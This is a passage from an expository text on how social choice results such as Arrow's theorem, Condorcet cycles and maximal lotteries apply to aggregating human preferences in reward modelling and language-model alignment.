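Arrow's theorem applies equally to any number of responses from three up, but the number affects how often majority vote fails to produce a ranking. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) say that a reward function captures the majority's preferences if it scores y above z whenever most annotators prefer y to z. They prove that, if no pair is tied, such a function exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

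They then assume that at least three annotators each draw a strict ranking of n responses, independently of one another. If all rankings are equally likely, as in the earlier calculation with 300 responses, the chance of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding a cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows. The same is true, with different constants, when some responses are better than others. In this version each response has a weight, and an annotator fills the ranking from the top, picking each next response with a probability proportional to its weight. All the weights must lie between two fixed positive limits.

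Liu and colleagues show that as the number of responses, n, grows, it also becomes unlikely that a single response beats all the others. If one did, a cycle among only mediocre responses might matter little. With three annotators, the chance of such a winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses make it about ten times less likely.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that annotators' rankings are largely random, with no shared dimension behind them. If an odd number of annotators had single-peaked preferences instead, there would be no cycle among any number of responses. The results also assume limits on the weights, which exclude the common situation where a few responses are vastly better than most others.

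In the version with unequal weights, the cycles come from the small number of annotators. A response's chance of beating another is its share of their combined weight, so a response with weight 3 beats one with weight 1 in 75% of rankings. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithms of the weights as scores. In the whole population, the response with the higher weight always wins the majority, so a reward function can capture the population's preferences perfectly. But in a panel of three annotators, the response with weight 1 wins the majority about 16% of the time, and among thousands of responses such reversals are almost certain to create a cycle. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully represent human preferences, but with unequal weights, their theorem supports this only for the majority preferences of a limited panel.

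### Responses that nobody has compared

A large response space does create a different problem. A million comparisons cover at most two million of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ responses, so the reward model has to generalise to nearly all of them. Halpern and colleagues add that it must generalise to prompts outside the data and from the annotators to a wider population. A separate score for each response would not generalise, so developers use parameters that each affect many scores.

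Ge and colleagues call the simplest case, the earlier model with weighted sums of features, linear social choice. As noted there, disagreement between people can make the fitted reward reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy note that three responses are not enough for this if they don't lie on a line, because a weighted sum of two features can give them any differences in score. Four responses are enough, for example:

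| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Two people give the features weights of 0.25 and 1, so they rank the responses A, B, D, C. A third person's weights are −1 and 0, which gives the ranking D, C, B, A. All three prefer D to C. But fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all their comparisons gives weights of about 0.34 and 0.19, so the reward model scores C at 0 and D slightly lower, at about −0.002. Ranking A above B, as the majority does, requires a positive weight on feature 1, and D has slightly less of that feature than C. As in the earlier one-person example, the two responses are too similar for this error to matter much.

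In this case, with β = 1, training would raise the probability of C relative to D by only about 0.2%. Ge and colleagues' proof also relies on pairs of nearly identical responses, so it shows that reversals can happen, but not that they are large or common. (One group's weights in the published proof are wrong, but *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* confirms that the error can be corrected.) Still, a reward that could score each response separately would rank D above C, so the reversal comes from the need to generalise.

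More flexible reward functions do not fully solve this problem. Hollender and Kraiczy's counterexample for polynomials of degree d needs only three voters and d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The responses are chosen to constrain the polynomial so tightly that it cannot also match the voters' preference on the one pair where they all agree. A language model has enough possible responses for this to happen with a polynomial of any realistic degree. But developers often train the features along with the final weights, and we don't know how often large networks trained this way contradict a preference that all annotators share.

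Using majority preferences instead of individual ones doesn't help either. Ge and colleagues prove that in linear social choice, any rule based only on which response the majority prefers in each pair must sometimes violate Pareto. Their solution builds a ranking from the top down. For each place, it chooses the response with the most majority wins among those that a weighted sum could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. A suitable ranking always exists, because each person's own ranking comes from a weighted sum and preserves every unanimous preference. If the majority preferences form a ranking that a weighted sum can express, the rule returns that ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy's repair, the evenly spread comparisons described earlier, does not guarantee this.

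*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* drops the assumption that weighted sums can express everyone's preferences. For example, if three responses have values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, a weighted sum can produce only two of the six strict rankings. The paper adds a separate correction, called slack, to each response's score. The method minimises the total slack needed for the scores to respect all unanimous preferences, along with the majority preferences that remain after some are dropped to break cycles. The slack of a response outside the data can't be known, so a second version also penalises the weighted sum itself for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of real people's preferences, the resulting weighted sum violated unanimous and majority preferences 16% less often than the Bradley–Terry fit.

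These repairs cannot restore all of Arrow's conditions. If weights can be positive or negative and the responses do not all lie on one line, the argument about free trios applies. A rule that ranks the responses, satisfies Pareto and has no dictator must then violate independence.

### Statements that nobody has listed

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) designed a method for choosing among alternatives that nobody has listed in advance. It selects a few statements to represent a population's views on a question, drawing on the finite or infinite set of all statements that anyone could write. Instead of searching the whole set, the method uses a language model to predict how a given person would rate a given statement, and to find the statement that would do best among a given group, judged by the r-th highest rating it would receive from that group.

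With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The method guarantees that no group of 20 is ignored: if all 20 would rate some possible statement at least 5, at least one of them gets a statement they rate at least 5. The method finds the statement with the best rating from its 20 most enthusiastic supporters, assigns it to them, and repeats the process with the remaining people.

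This works because when the method removes the first member of such a group, all 20 are still present, so there is a statement that 20 people would rate at 5 or higher. The method must therefore have found a statement at least as good, and the person it removes is one of that statement's supporters. The argument holds for any number of possible statements, provided that the language model answers correctly.

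A prompt can hold only a limited number of people's opinions. If each request for a new statement can cover at most an eighth of the n people, Fish and colleagues prove that guaranteeing k representative statements can take at least (2/k) · exp(n/12k) requests. For 10,000 people and five statements, that is about 10⁷² requests. The proof relies on a strange population in which any group of a certain size has a statement that its members like and nobody else does.

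When preferences are less extreme, asking a random sample of people is enough. The sample size needed depends on a measure of how complex people's preferences are, not on the size of the population. This measure is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible statements, which is only about 16,600 for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ statements. But the formula for the sample size also includes k⁴ and an unspecified constant, so the sample could still be impractically large.

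Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion policy, using GPT-4o to turn the opinions of 100 US residents into five statements. They then assigned each of 100 other people one of the statements, and 84 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". GPT-4o predicted ratings fairly well. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87% of the time.

A follow-up paper with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), shows how such errors limit any method of this kind. Suppose predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β points, and new statements can fall up to δ points short of the best possible. Then no method can guarantee that every group will end up less than 2β + δ points short of the representation it could have had. With β = 1 and δ = 0.5, this limit is 2.5 points on a seven-point scale.

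Fish and colleagues' guarantee does not conflict with Arrow's theorem, because their method produces a set of statements instead of a ranking and compares different people's ratings. It counts one person's "very well" as higher than another person's "well", a comparison that Arrow's rankings do not allow. The number of possible statements plays no part, since the method would give the same guarantee with only ten to choose from.

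## Responses that depend on the prompt and on the model that wrote them

Arrow's theorem assumes that everyone ranks the same fixed set of alternatives. But in training on human feedback, each prompt has its own set of responses, and the responses that annotators compare usually come from the model being trained.

### Each prompt as a separate problem

Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons provide evidence about a separate ranking for each prompt rather than a single ranking of all responses.

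Arrow's theorem can apply to the responses to a single prompt, without comparisons across prompts. If a rule produces a group ranking of the responses to every prompt and satisfies Arrow's independence condition, the group ranking for each prompt depends only on people's rankings of the responses to that prompt. The rule therefore contains an ordinary social welfare function for each prompt. If a prompt has at least three responses and its function meets Arrow's other conditions, that function has a dictator.

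Letting opinions about one prompt affect the ranking of answers to another does not avoid Arrow's result. Suppose the group ranking of some medical answers could depend on what people think of sonnets, but independence still held among the medical answers. Then for any fixed set of opinions about sonnets, one person would be a dictator over the medical answers, though which person could depend on those opinions.

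### One set of parameters for all prompts

The same parameters determine a model's behaviour on every prompt, so some combinations of group rankings may be impossible. This can create Arrow's problem even if no prompt has more than two responses.

For example, suppose a reward must be a weighted sum of two features, and each of three prompts has two possible responses. The table gives the first response's features minus the second's, and how many points better each person thinks the first response is.

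| Prompt | Difference in features | Person 1 (weights 1, 1) | Person 2 (weights 1, −2) | Person 3 (weights −2, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | −2 | 1 | 1 |

On every prompt, two of the three people prefer the first response. But no choice of weights gives the first response a higher score on all three prompts, because the three differences in score add up to zero.

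This is a Condorcet cycle spread over three prompts. Prompt 1 stands for A against B, prompt 2 for B against C, and prompt 3 for C against A. The combinations of verdicts that some weights can produce correspond exactly to the possible rankings of A, B and C, so Arrow's theorem applies to the three prompts together. If a rule settles each prompt using only people's views on that prompt, respects unanimity and has no dictator, it will sometimes return verdicts that no weights can produce.

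Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a partial way around this. Under their assumptions, a developer can hold a separate vote on each choice the model will face, and a single setting of the parameters can then give every person the same total benefit as those votes would, exactly or as closely as we like. In the example, compared with random answers, following the majority on every prompt gives each person two gains of one point and one loss of two points, for a net change of zero. Setting both weights to zero makes the model answer at random, which gives everyone the same total. The individual answers still differ, because the model no longer reliably gives the majority's preferred answer to any prompt.

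### Qiu's representative social choice

Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, combines many prompts and limited combinations of rankings in one framework, and adds the fact that developers see only a sample of people's preferences. The framework has four parts:

- Issues: each issue has N possible outcomes, and each person ranks the outcomes of every issue. For a language model, an issue can be a prompt and the outcomes can be candidate responses.
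- A saliency distribution: this gives each issue a probability, which represents both its importance and how often it appears in the data.
- A sample: each entry pairs an issue, drawn from the saliency distribution, with the ranking that a randomly drawn person has for that issue.
- An attainable set: these are the combinations of group rankings, one for each issue, that the rule may return. For a language model, they are the combinations that some possible policy can realise.

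The rule does not use people's identities, so groups of the same size have the same power. If a group with less than half the population could force either order of two outcomes, a separate group of the same size could force the opposite order at the same time, which is impossible. Non-dictatorship therefore holds automatically.

Qiu's positive result is for issues with two outcomes. The majority rule in this framework chooses the attainable combination that agrees with the largest share of the sampled verdicts. In the example with three prompts, following the majority everywhere would agree with 67% of verdicts, but the best attainable combinations agree with only 56%. Qiu proves that the majority rule's choice is probably almost as good for the whole population as the best attainable combination. With probability at least 1 − δ, its share of agreement falls short by at most 2ε, provided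 that the sample size is at least

(c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

Here c is a constant and V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of issues on which every combination of verdicts is possible. In the example V is 2, because the weights can produce every combination of verdicts on any two prompts but not on all three. The number of prompts does not appear in the formula, so there can be infinitely many. But V can be enormous for a large neural network, and the required sample grows with V.

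Qiu gives the pairwise comparisons used to train language models as an example of two-way issues. Each comparison has two outcomes, but a prompt has many possible responses. Even if we treat each pair of responses as a separate issue, the verdicts must form a ranking, because a reward function cannot represent a cycle. The majority rule then becomes the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise judgements. For the 23 people in the earlier example, this ranking is B, C, A. It agrees with 39 of their 69 judgements, although a majority prefers A to B. The Kemeny rule violates Arrow's independence condition, so Qiu's positive result is compatible with Arrow's theorem. The result also does not cover Bradley–Terry training, which ranks C first in this example.

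Qiu's weak impossibility theorem shows that no rule can meet three conditions at once when issues have three or more outcomes and every combination of rankings is attainable. Each condition may fail on an unlucky sample, but the chance of failure must shrink exponentially as the sample grows.

- Pareto: suppose two attainable results are the same except that outcomes c and d have swapped places on one issue. If everyone prefers c to d, the rule does not return the result with d above c.
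- Independence: if two populations differ on only one issue, and the same share of each prefers c to d there, the rule puts c and d in the same order for both.
- Convergence: unless the population is evenly split between c and d, the rule settles on one order for them.

Arrow did not need the convergence condition because his rules do not involve chance. The condition excludes, for example, a rule that copies the ranking of one randomly drawn annotator. To prove the theorem, Qiu divides the population into an odd number of equal groups and gives everyone in a group the same ranking. No pair can then be tied, so with a large enough sample the rule behaves like an ordinary social welfare function with the groups as its voters. Arrow's theorem therefore applies.

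The strong impossibility theorem applies to any attainable set that meets one condition. Qiu calls the order "c above d" privileged if, whenever an attainable result has d above c, swapping the two gives another attainable result. An issue is cyclically privileged if arrows drawn from c to d for each privileged order "c above d" form a loop through at least three outcomes. Qiu shows that if "c above d" and "d above e" are both privileged, so is "c above e". Every pair in a loop is therefore privileged in both directions, and the rule could put the outcomes in the loop in any order without changing anything else.

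If at least one issue has such a loop, no rule meets Pareto, independence and convergence, even if independence and convergence apply only to pairs privileged in both directions. For these pairs, independence also requires the same result when the two populations differ on other issues.

Qiu also proves a partial converse. For any pattern of arrows without such a loop, at least one attainable set has those arrows (and perhaps more) and a rule that meets all three conditions. But an attainable set without a loop can still have a version of Arrow's problem. In the example with three prompts, no order is privileged, because changing one verdict can always lead to a combination that no weights can produce. Qiu's independence condition therefore requires nothing, but by Arrow's theorem the rule still cannot settle each prompt separately.

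A language model meets the loop condition only if three responses to some prompt can be put in any order while every other ranking stays the same. This is plausible for a limited list of very different prompts, since a large network can fit almost any scores for them. It is probably false for the set of all prompts. If two prompts differ only by a comma, training can hardly reverse the order of the answers to one without changing the order for the other. Treating near-identical prompts as a single issue makes the condition more realistic.

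Qiu argues that language models have privileged orders because they have default answers and treat similar cases alike, but acknowledges that these tendencies are less clear-cut than the definition requires. A default answer is also privileged in only one direction, so it does not create a loop by itself.

The framework's data also differ from actual training data. Each entry in Qiu's sample is a full ranking, while most annotators only compare pairs. The impossibility still holds for pairs, because a rule that met the conditions using only pairs could also meet them when given full rankings, by ignoring the extra information.

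### When comparison responses come from the model

A response's Borda count is its average win rate against other responses, so it depends on which responses it is compared with. Halpern and colleagues therefore define it relative to the distribution those responses are drawn from.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a short answer A, a well-written long answer B and a badly written long answer C. Of the annotators, 60% rank them A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with either of the others. B wins only 40% against A, but always beats C. If the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from the same distribution, and a response compared with itself counts as half a win, the results are:

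| Shares of A, B and C in the comparisons | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | A's fitted score minus B's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.555 | 0.505 | 0.21 |
| One third each | 0.567 | 0.633 | −0.31 |

A has the higher count when C makes up less than 20% of the responses, and B does when C makes up more. People's preferences are the same in both cases, but frequent comparisons with a bad long answer make the good long answer look better.

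Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the fitted scores depend on the sampling distribution whenever the Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce the preferences exactly. The fitted model has to match each response's average win rate, so if it gets one pair wrong, errors on other pairs must cancel that error. Sampling one member of the pair more often gives the error more weight, and the errors no longer cancel. With enough data, a model that predicts the outcome of each pair directly avoids this problem, but its predictions can contain cycles, so they may not give a ranking.

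In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study how far the order of responses can change. They analyse identity preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on comparisons. In its exact solution, the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities is β times its Borda count, plus a constant. Ranking responses by this ratio therefore gives the same order as an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit.

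When one response beats every other by majority vote, no fixed sampling distribution always ranks it first, but for any given preferences some distribution does. For example, if nearly all the sampled responses are that response, its count is about one half and every other response's count is lower. A developer would have to know something about the preferences to choose this distribution.

Chen and colleagues also show that, for some preferences without a majority cycle, the sampling distribution can put the best response in any place except last. The best response cannot come last because it wins at least half the time against every other response, while the average count, weighted by the sampling distribution, is exactly one half.

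The order is safe if preferences are strongly transitive. This means that if A ranks above B and B above C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. All Bradley–Terry preferences meet this condition. The example with short and long answers does not, because A beats C only 60% of the time, while B always beats C.

These results assume that the developer draws the two responses in a pair independently. If some pairs are missing, the outcome can depend even more on the data. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a Condorcet cycle. If the three people from the first example of a cycle compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted scores rank A first and give it an 80% chance of beating C, although two of the three people prefer C to A. If they compare only B with C and C with A, the scores rank B first.

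*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) constructs a long chain of responses in which nearly all comparisons are between neighbours. The response at the end of the chain gets the highest reward, but its average utility approaches zero as the chain grows.

Developers often sample new responses during training, so changes in the model affect which responses are compared. In the example with short and long answers, suppose the model starts with a probability of one third for each response. After training on the first reward model with β = 1, the probabilities are about 38% for A, 51% for B and 11% for C. Because C is now below 20%, a reward model fitted to new responses ranks A above B. Nearly all the probability goes to A if the developer repeats the sampling, fitting and training many times, starting each round from the latest model, whereas nearly all of it goes to B if the developer keeps the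 first reward model and makes the penalty very weak.

With a Condorcet cycle, there may be no stable result. If most sampled responses are A, the response that beats A gets the highest count. Once the model mostly produces that response, the one that beats it gets the highest count instead. Chen and colleagues prove that training can keep oscillating this way if the updates are large and most comparisons come from the current model. They also find settings that guarantee convergence.

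These examples are consistent with Arrow's assumption that each person has a fixed ranking, because the annotators rank A, B and C in the same way throughout. We can treat the starting model, the sampling method and the number of training rounds as parts of one rule. With enough data to remove the effects of chance, this rule turns each profile into a final ranking of the responses, so Arrow's theorem applies to it. If training never settles, the rule produces no final ranking.

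### Preferences that depend on the menu

People's preferences can also depend on what is on offer. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Amartya Sen considers a person who wants a large slice of cake but is too polite to take the largest. Offered a small and a medium slice, this person takes the small one. If there is also a large slice, they take the medium one. The motive is clear and reasonable, but no single ranking of the slices explains both choices.

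An annotator who likes detail but distrusts the longest answer on the screen would behave the same way. Shown a short, a medium and a long answer, she would choose the medium one, and a developer who breaks that choice into pairs would record that she prefers medium to short. If the developer showed her only those two, she would choose the short one, because the medium answer would then be the longest.

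A menu can also convey information. In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would leave if the acquaintance also offered cocaine. Similarly, an annotator may think well of a medical answer until she sees another that mentions a dangerous side effect.

Menu-dependent preferences break Arrow's assumption that each individual has a fixed ranking. One fix is to describe each alternative together with its menu, so that "the medium slice when it is the largest" and "the medium slice when there is a larger one" count as different alternatives. This restores a ranking in principle, but annotators never compare the same response across two menus. It is also unclear which menu should count, since chatbot users usually see only one answer.

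Arrow's impossibility result still holds if people's preferences may depend on the menu. A rule for combining such preferences must also work when everyone happens to have a fixed ranking. If it met Arrow's conditions in general, it would meet them in that special case, and by Arrow's theorem no rule can do that.

### Hidden context

The reward model can also lack information about the person who made a comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the date, or whether the instructions asked for helpful or harmless responses.

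They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users consider an answer that mentions the grant one point worse, and the other 20% consider it ten points better. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2 points, but answers that mention it lose 80% of comparisons, so training discourages them.

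Hidden context does not always distort the order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores normally rank responses by average utility if hidden context only adds independent, identically distributed noise to each response's utility. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition, because the variation is concentrated on the answer that mentions the grant.

A reward model can detect some hidden context if it predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on the comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness described earlier. In one version, the text of the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two datasets without labels. With another version, they scored each response by the low end of its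 range. Harmful responses then scored above safe ones 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model, while accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

Arrow's theorem assumes that each voter has one fixed ranking. This can still be true if the only hidden context is the annotator's identity, since the reward model's training data omits only whose ranking each comparison reflects. If one person judges differently on different days or under different instructions, that person has several rankings, which breaks the assumption. We can then treat each person in each situation as a separate voter, and Arrow's theorem applies to this larger group.

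Developers can also make the context visible to the model. If students state their family's income in the prompt, what was one prompt becomes two, and the model can mention the grant only to the students who want to hear about it. Arrow's theorem still applies to each prompt, but the people who write the same prompt now have less to disagree about.

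## Outputs drawn by chance instead of chosen

A language model usually samples its answers, so the same prompt can produce different responses. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* therefore treats the model as a rule that turns people's preferences into a lottery over responses instead of a ranking.

Choosing outputs by lottery might weaken Arrow's conclusion in two ways. First, people's preferences between lotteries reveal how strongly they feel about single responses, while rankings of those responses reveal only their order. Second, a lottery can share influence among people who disagree, so that nobody has to be a dictator. Researchers had explored both possibilities by 1980, with mostly discouraging results.

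### Lotteries and strength of preference

Suppose Ann prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. If she ranks lotteries by expected utility, B is worth 0.8 to her on a scale where A is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Arrow's rules take only rankings of the alternatives as input, so they can't use this information. In 1967, the economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that the impossibility would hold even if they could. Schmeidler and Kalai proved a version of this conjecture for four or more alternatives in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (1977).

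In Schmeidler and Kalai's setting, the people and the group all rank lotteries by expected utility. Independence applies to menus of alternatives. For example, the group's ranking of all the lotteries over A, B and C may depend only on how each person ranks those lotteries. Any rule that meets this condition and Pareto must copy one person's preferences. Schmeidler and Kalai also assumed that the rule was continuous, but Brandl and Brandt report that Hylland's 1980 comment, also titled *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, showed that this assumption is unnecessary.

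It may seem that we could simply put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and add them up. Brandl and Brandt show how this violates independence:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4/3 | 1 | 0 |

The group prefers A to B. Suppose person 1 comes to value B at 1/2. The total for B rises to 3/2 and the group now prefers B, although person 1 still prefers A to B and person 2 has not changed. Person 1 has only changed how they compare B with C. A person's utility scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can measure how strongly they prefer A to B only by bringing in a third alternative. Independence rules this out when the menu contains just A and B. Average scores satisfied the version of independence in Dai and Fleisig's restatement because that version assumes that one person's points are comparable with another's.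 Preferences between lotteries do not allow this comparison.

Brandl and Brandt prove that if people rank lotteries by expected utility and the rule treats everyone equally, Arrow's conditions are compatible in only one case. Each person must divide the alternatives into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable, and be indifferent within each class. The rule then ranks alternatives by how many people approve of them. This might describe annotators who care only whether an answer is correct, but not those who also prefer some correct answers to others.

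### Sharing power by chance

Salvador Barberà and Hugo Sonnenschein studied rules that draw the group ranking at random. Under their version of independence, the chance that A ranks above B depends only on how each person ranks A and B. As Picot (2012) explains in *Random aggregation without the Pareto principle*, they proved in 1978 that under this condition and Pareto, every set of people has a fixed chance, called its power, of imposing its shared preference on a pair of alternatives. Picot shows that these fixed chances exist even without Pareto.

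A Condorcet cycle limits how a rule can distribute this power. Suppose group 1 ranks the alternatives A, B, C, group 2 ranks them B, C, A, and group 3, which contains everyone else, ranks them C, A, B. No ranking can have A above B, B above C and C above A, so any ranking without ties must reverse at least one of these comparisons. Only group 2 wants B above A, only group 3 wants C above B, and only group 1 wants A above C, so the powers of the three groups must add up to at least 1.

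Two groups together therefore have at most the sum of their separate powers, because their combined power and the power of everyone else add up to exactly 1. Everyone together has a power of 1 by the Pareto condition, so the powers of all the individuals add up to at least 1. If the rule does not use chance, each person's power is either 0 or 1, so somebody has a power of 1 and is Arrow's dictator. A rule that uses chance can share power equally, for example by copying the ranking of a randomly drawn person.

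This kind of sharing also protects views that a developer might want to suppress. Suppose a rule treats everyone equally, and 1% of people prefer a dangerous answer to a refusal. The population can be divided into 100 groups of that size, all with equal power, so each group must have a power of at least 1%. The rule must therefore rank the dangerous answer above the refusal at least 1% of the time, even if the other 99% object.

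Valenciano and Barbera (1983), in *Collective Probabilistic Judgements*, consider rules that allow ties and give a probability for each pair without drawing a whole ranking. They describe conditions under which a similar limit holds, so that two groups' combined power to prevent an alternative from being declared worse than another is at most the sum of their separate powers.

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), the philosopher Allan Gibbard studied rules that draw a winner instead of a ranking. He replaced Arrow's independence with strategy-proofness, which means that nobody can get a lottery with a higher expected utility by misreporting their ranking. One strategy-proof scheme draws a ballot at random and chooses its top alternative. Another draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them.

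Gibbard proves that every strategy-proof scheme is a random mixture of schemes that either depend on only one person's ranking or choose between two fixed alternatives. If there are at least three alternatives and the scheme must never choose one that everyone ranks below some other alternative, it must be a random mixture of dictatorships. If everyone must also have an equal chance of being the dictator, the result is random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and chooses that person's favourite. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015) shows that this scheme's advantages do not carry over to people who are indifferent between some alternatives, as annotators often are.

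Random dictatorship can also miss a good compromise. Suppose half of a population values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, the other half values A at 0 and B at 1, and everyone values a balanced answer C at 0.9. Random dictatorship never chooses C, because it is nobody's favourite, so everyone has an expected utility of 0.5 when they could have had 0.9. Gibbard proves that ordinary dictatorships are the only strategy-proof schemes that never leave everyone with less expected utility than they could have had. He calls schemes like random dictatorship "grossly defective" for making community decisions.

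Both of Gibbard's conclusions about dictatorship still hold when people report utilities instead of rankings, a result that Brandt (2026), in *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility*, credits to Hylland. Ruling out majority cycles allows other strategy-proof rules. Brandt (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, considers profiles in which one alternative beats every other by majority vote. If the number of voters is odd, choosing that alternative is strategy-proof, and so is choosing at random between this rule and dictatorships.

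Gibbard's theorem matters for training only if annotators might misreport their preferences to influence the model. Paid annotators with no stake in the outcome have little reason to misreport them. Barberà and Sonnenschein's result applies even if everyone reports honestly.

### Dropping transitivity

In the book that introduced his theorem, Arrow suggested that a broader concept of rationality that takes probability distributions into account might resolve the paradox. Brandl and Brandt's theorem shows one way to do this. It does not require individual or group preferences between lotteries to be transitive.

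Transitivity guarantees that every finite set of options has a best one. Rock–paper–scissors has no best move because each move loses to another, but a player who picks each move at random a third of the time has no disadvantage against any opponent. A similar guarantee holds whenever the set of options includes every random mixture of its members, as the set of all lotteries over some responses does.

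Brandl and Brandt therefore require preferences between lotteries to be continuous and convex. Under convexity, for example, someone who prefers two lotteries to a third also prefers any mixture of those two to the third. Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that under these conditions, the menu always contains a lottery to which no other is preferred, even if preferences contain cycles. Choosing such lotteries also satisfies contraction consistency, which means that a chosen lottery remains a valid choice when the menu shrinks, if it is still available.

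With a further technical condition about symmetry, we can describe a person's preferences by a number φ(A, B) for each pair of alternatives. This number is positive if the person prefers A to B, and φ(B, A) = −φ(A, B). The person prefers one lottery to another if the average of φ(A, B) is positive when we draw A from the first lottery and B independently from the second. Expected utility is the special case where φ(A, B) is the utility of A minus the utility of B.

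Brandl and Brandt then impose Pareto, independence and anonymity (the rule treats all people alike). People must be able to have any ranking of the alternatives, and independence applies to menus of alternatives, as in Schmeidler and Kalai's theorem. If there are at least four alternatives, these conditions are compatible only if each person's φ takes only the values 1, 0 and −1, up to a change of scale. This means that people must prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better response when we draw one response from each. The strength of a preference can't count, because a person's preferences over the menu of A and B depend only on which of the two they prefer. Adding up utilities failed for the same reason.

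With at least five alternatives, only one rule remains, which adds up everyone's φ. To compare two lotteries, we can imagine drawing one response from each and then a person at random. The group prefers the lottery whose response this person is more likely to prefer. When each lottery contains only one response, this is majority vote. Arrow's proof fails for this rule because the proof infers that A is above C whenever A is above B and B is above C, which majority vote doesn't guarantee.

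*Jackpot!* cites this theorem as evidence that only one rule for choosing lotteries meets Arrow's main conditions. The theorem does show this, but the result depends heavily on its premises. With at least four alternatives, the impossibility returns if each person's preferences between lotteries must be transitive. It also returns if independence must hold for every convex set of lotteries, not just for sets that contain all the lotteries over some alternatives.

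### Maximal lotteries

For two responses a and b, let M(a, b) be the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. This is the majority margin. The expected margin of lottery p against lottery q is

sum over all a and b of p(a) · q(b) · M(a, b).

A maximal lottery is a lottery whose expected margin is at least zero against every other lottery. Checking it against each single response is enough, because its expected margin against a lottery is an average of its expected margins against the responses in that lottery.

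*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) describes the main properties of maximal lotteries. At least one always exists, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. There is exactly one if the number of people is odd and nobody is indifferent between responses. If some response beats every other by majority vote, the maximal lottery always chooses it.

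Brandl and Brandt's earlier paper has an example with 100 people and four options, which we can read as responses to a prompt:

| People | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

A is preferred to B by the 25 and the 45, while the other 30 people prefer B, so the margin is 70 − 30 = 40. The other margins follow in the same way:

| Margin of | against A | against B | against C | against D |
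| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 40 | −10 | 80 |
| B | −40 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| C | 10 | −10 | 0 | 80 |
| D | −80 | 10 | −80 | 0 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. D beats only B. The maximal lottery gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each, C a probability of 2/3, and D none. Its expected margins are:

- against A: 1/6 · (−40) + 2/3 · 10 = 0
- against B: 1/6 · 40 + 2/3 · (−10) = 0
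- against C: 1/6 · (−10) + 1/6 · 10 = 0
- against D: 1/6 · 80 + 1/6 · (−10) + 2/3 · 80 = 65

None of these is negative, so no lottery beats this one. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the highest probability because the margin between A and B is 40 votes, while the other two margins are 10 each.

If D is removed, the margins among A, B and C stay the same. The lottery gave D no probability, so the first three calculations don't change and the lottery is still maximal. If D instead stays available and everyone moves it to the top of their ranking, the group would choose D for certain, but its preferences between lotteries over A, B and C would stay the same. Independence allows this because it restricts only how the group compares those lotteries.

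Other rules give different results for this profile. The Borda count gives A 205 points, C 190, B 130 and D 75, so ideal reward learning would score A highest, although 55 of the 100 people prefer C to A. Random dictatorship would choose A with probability 25%, B with 20%, C with 45% and D with 10%, even though 90 people prefer A to D. A beats the option drawn from this lottery by an expected margin of 11.5 people.

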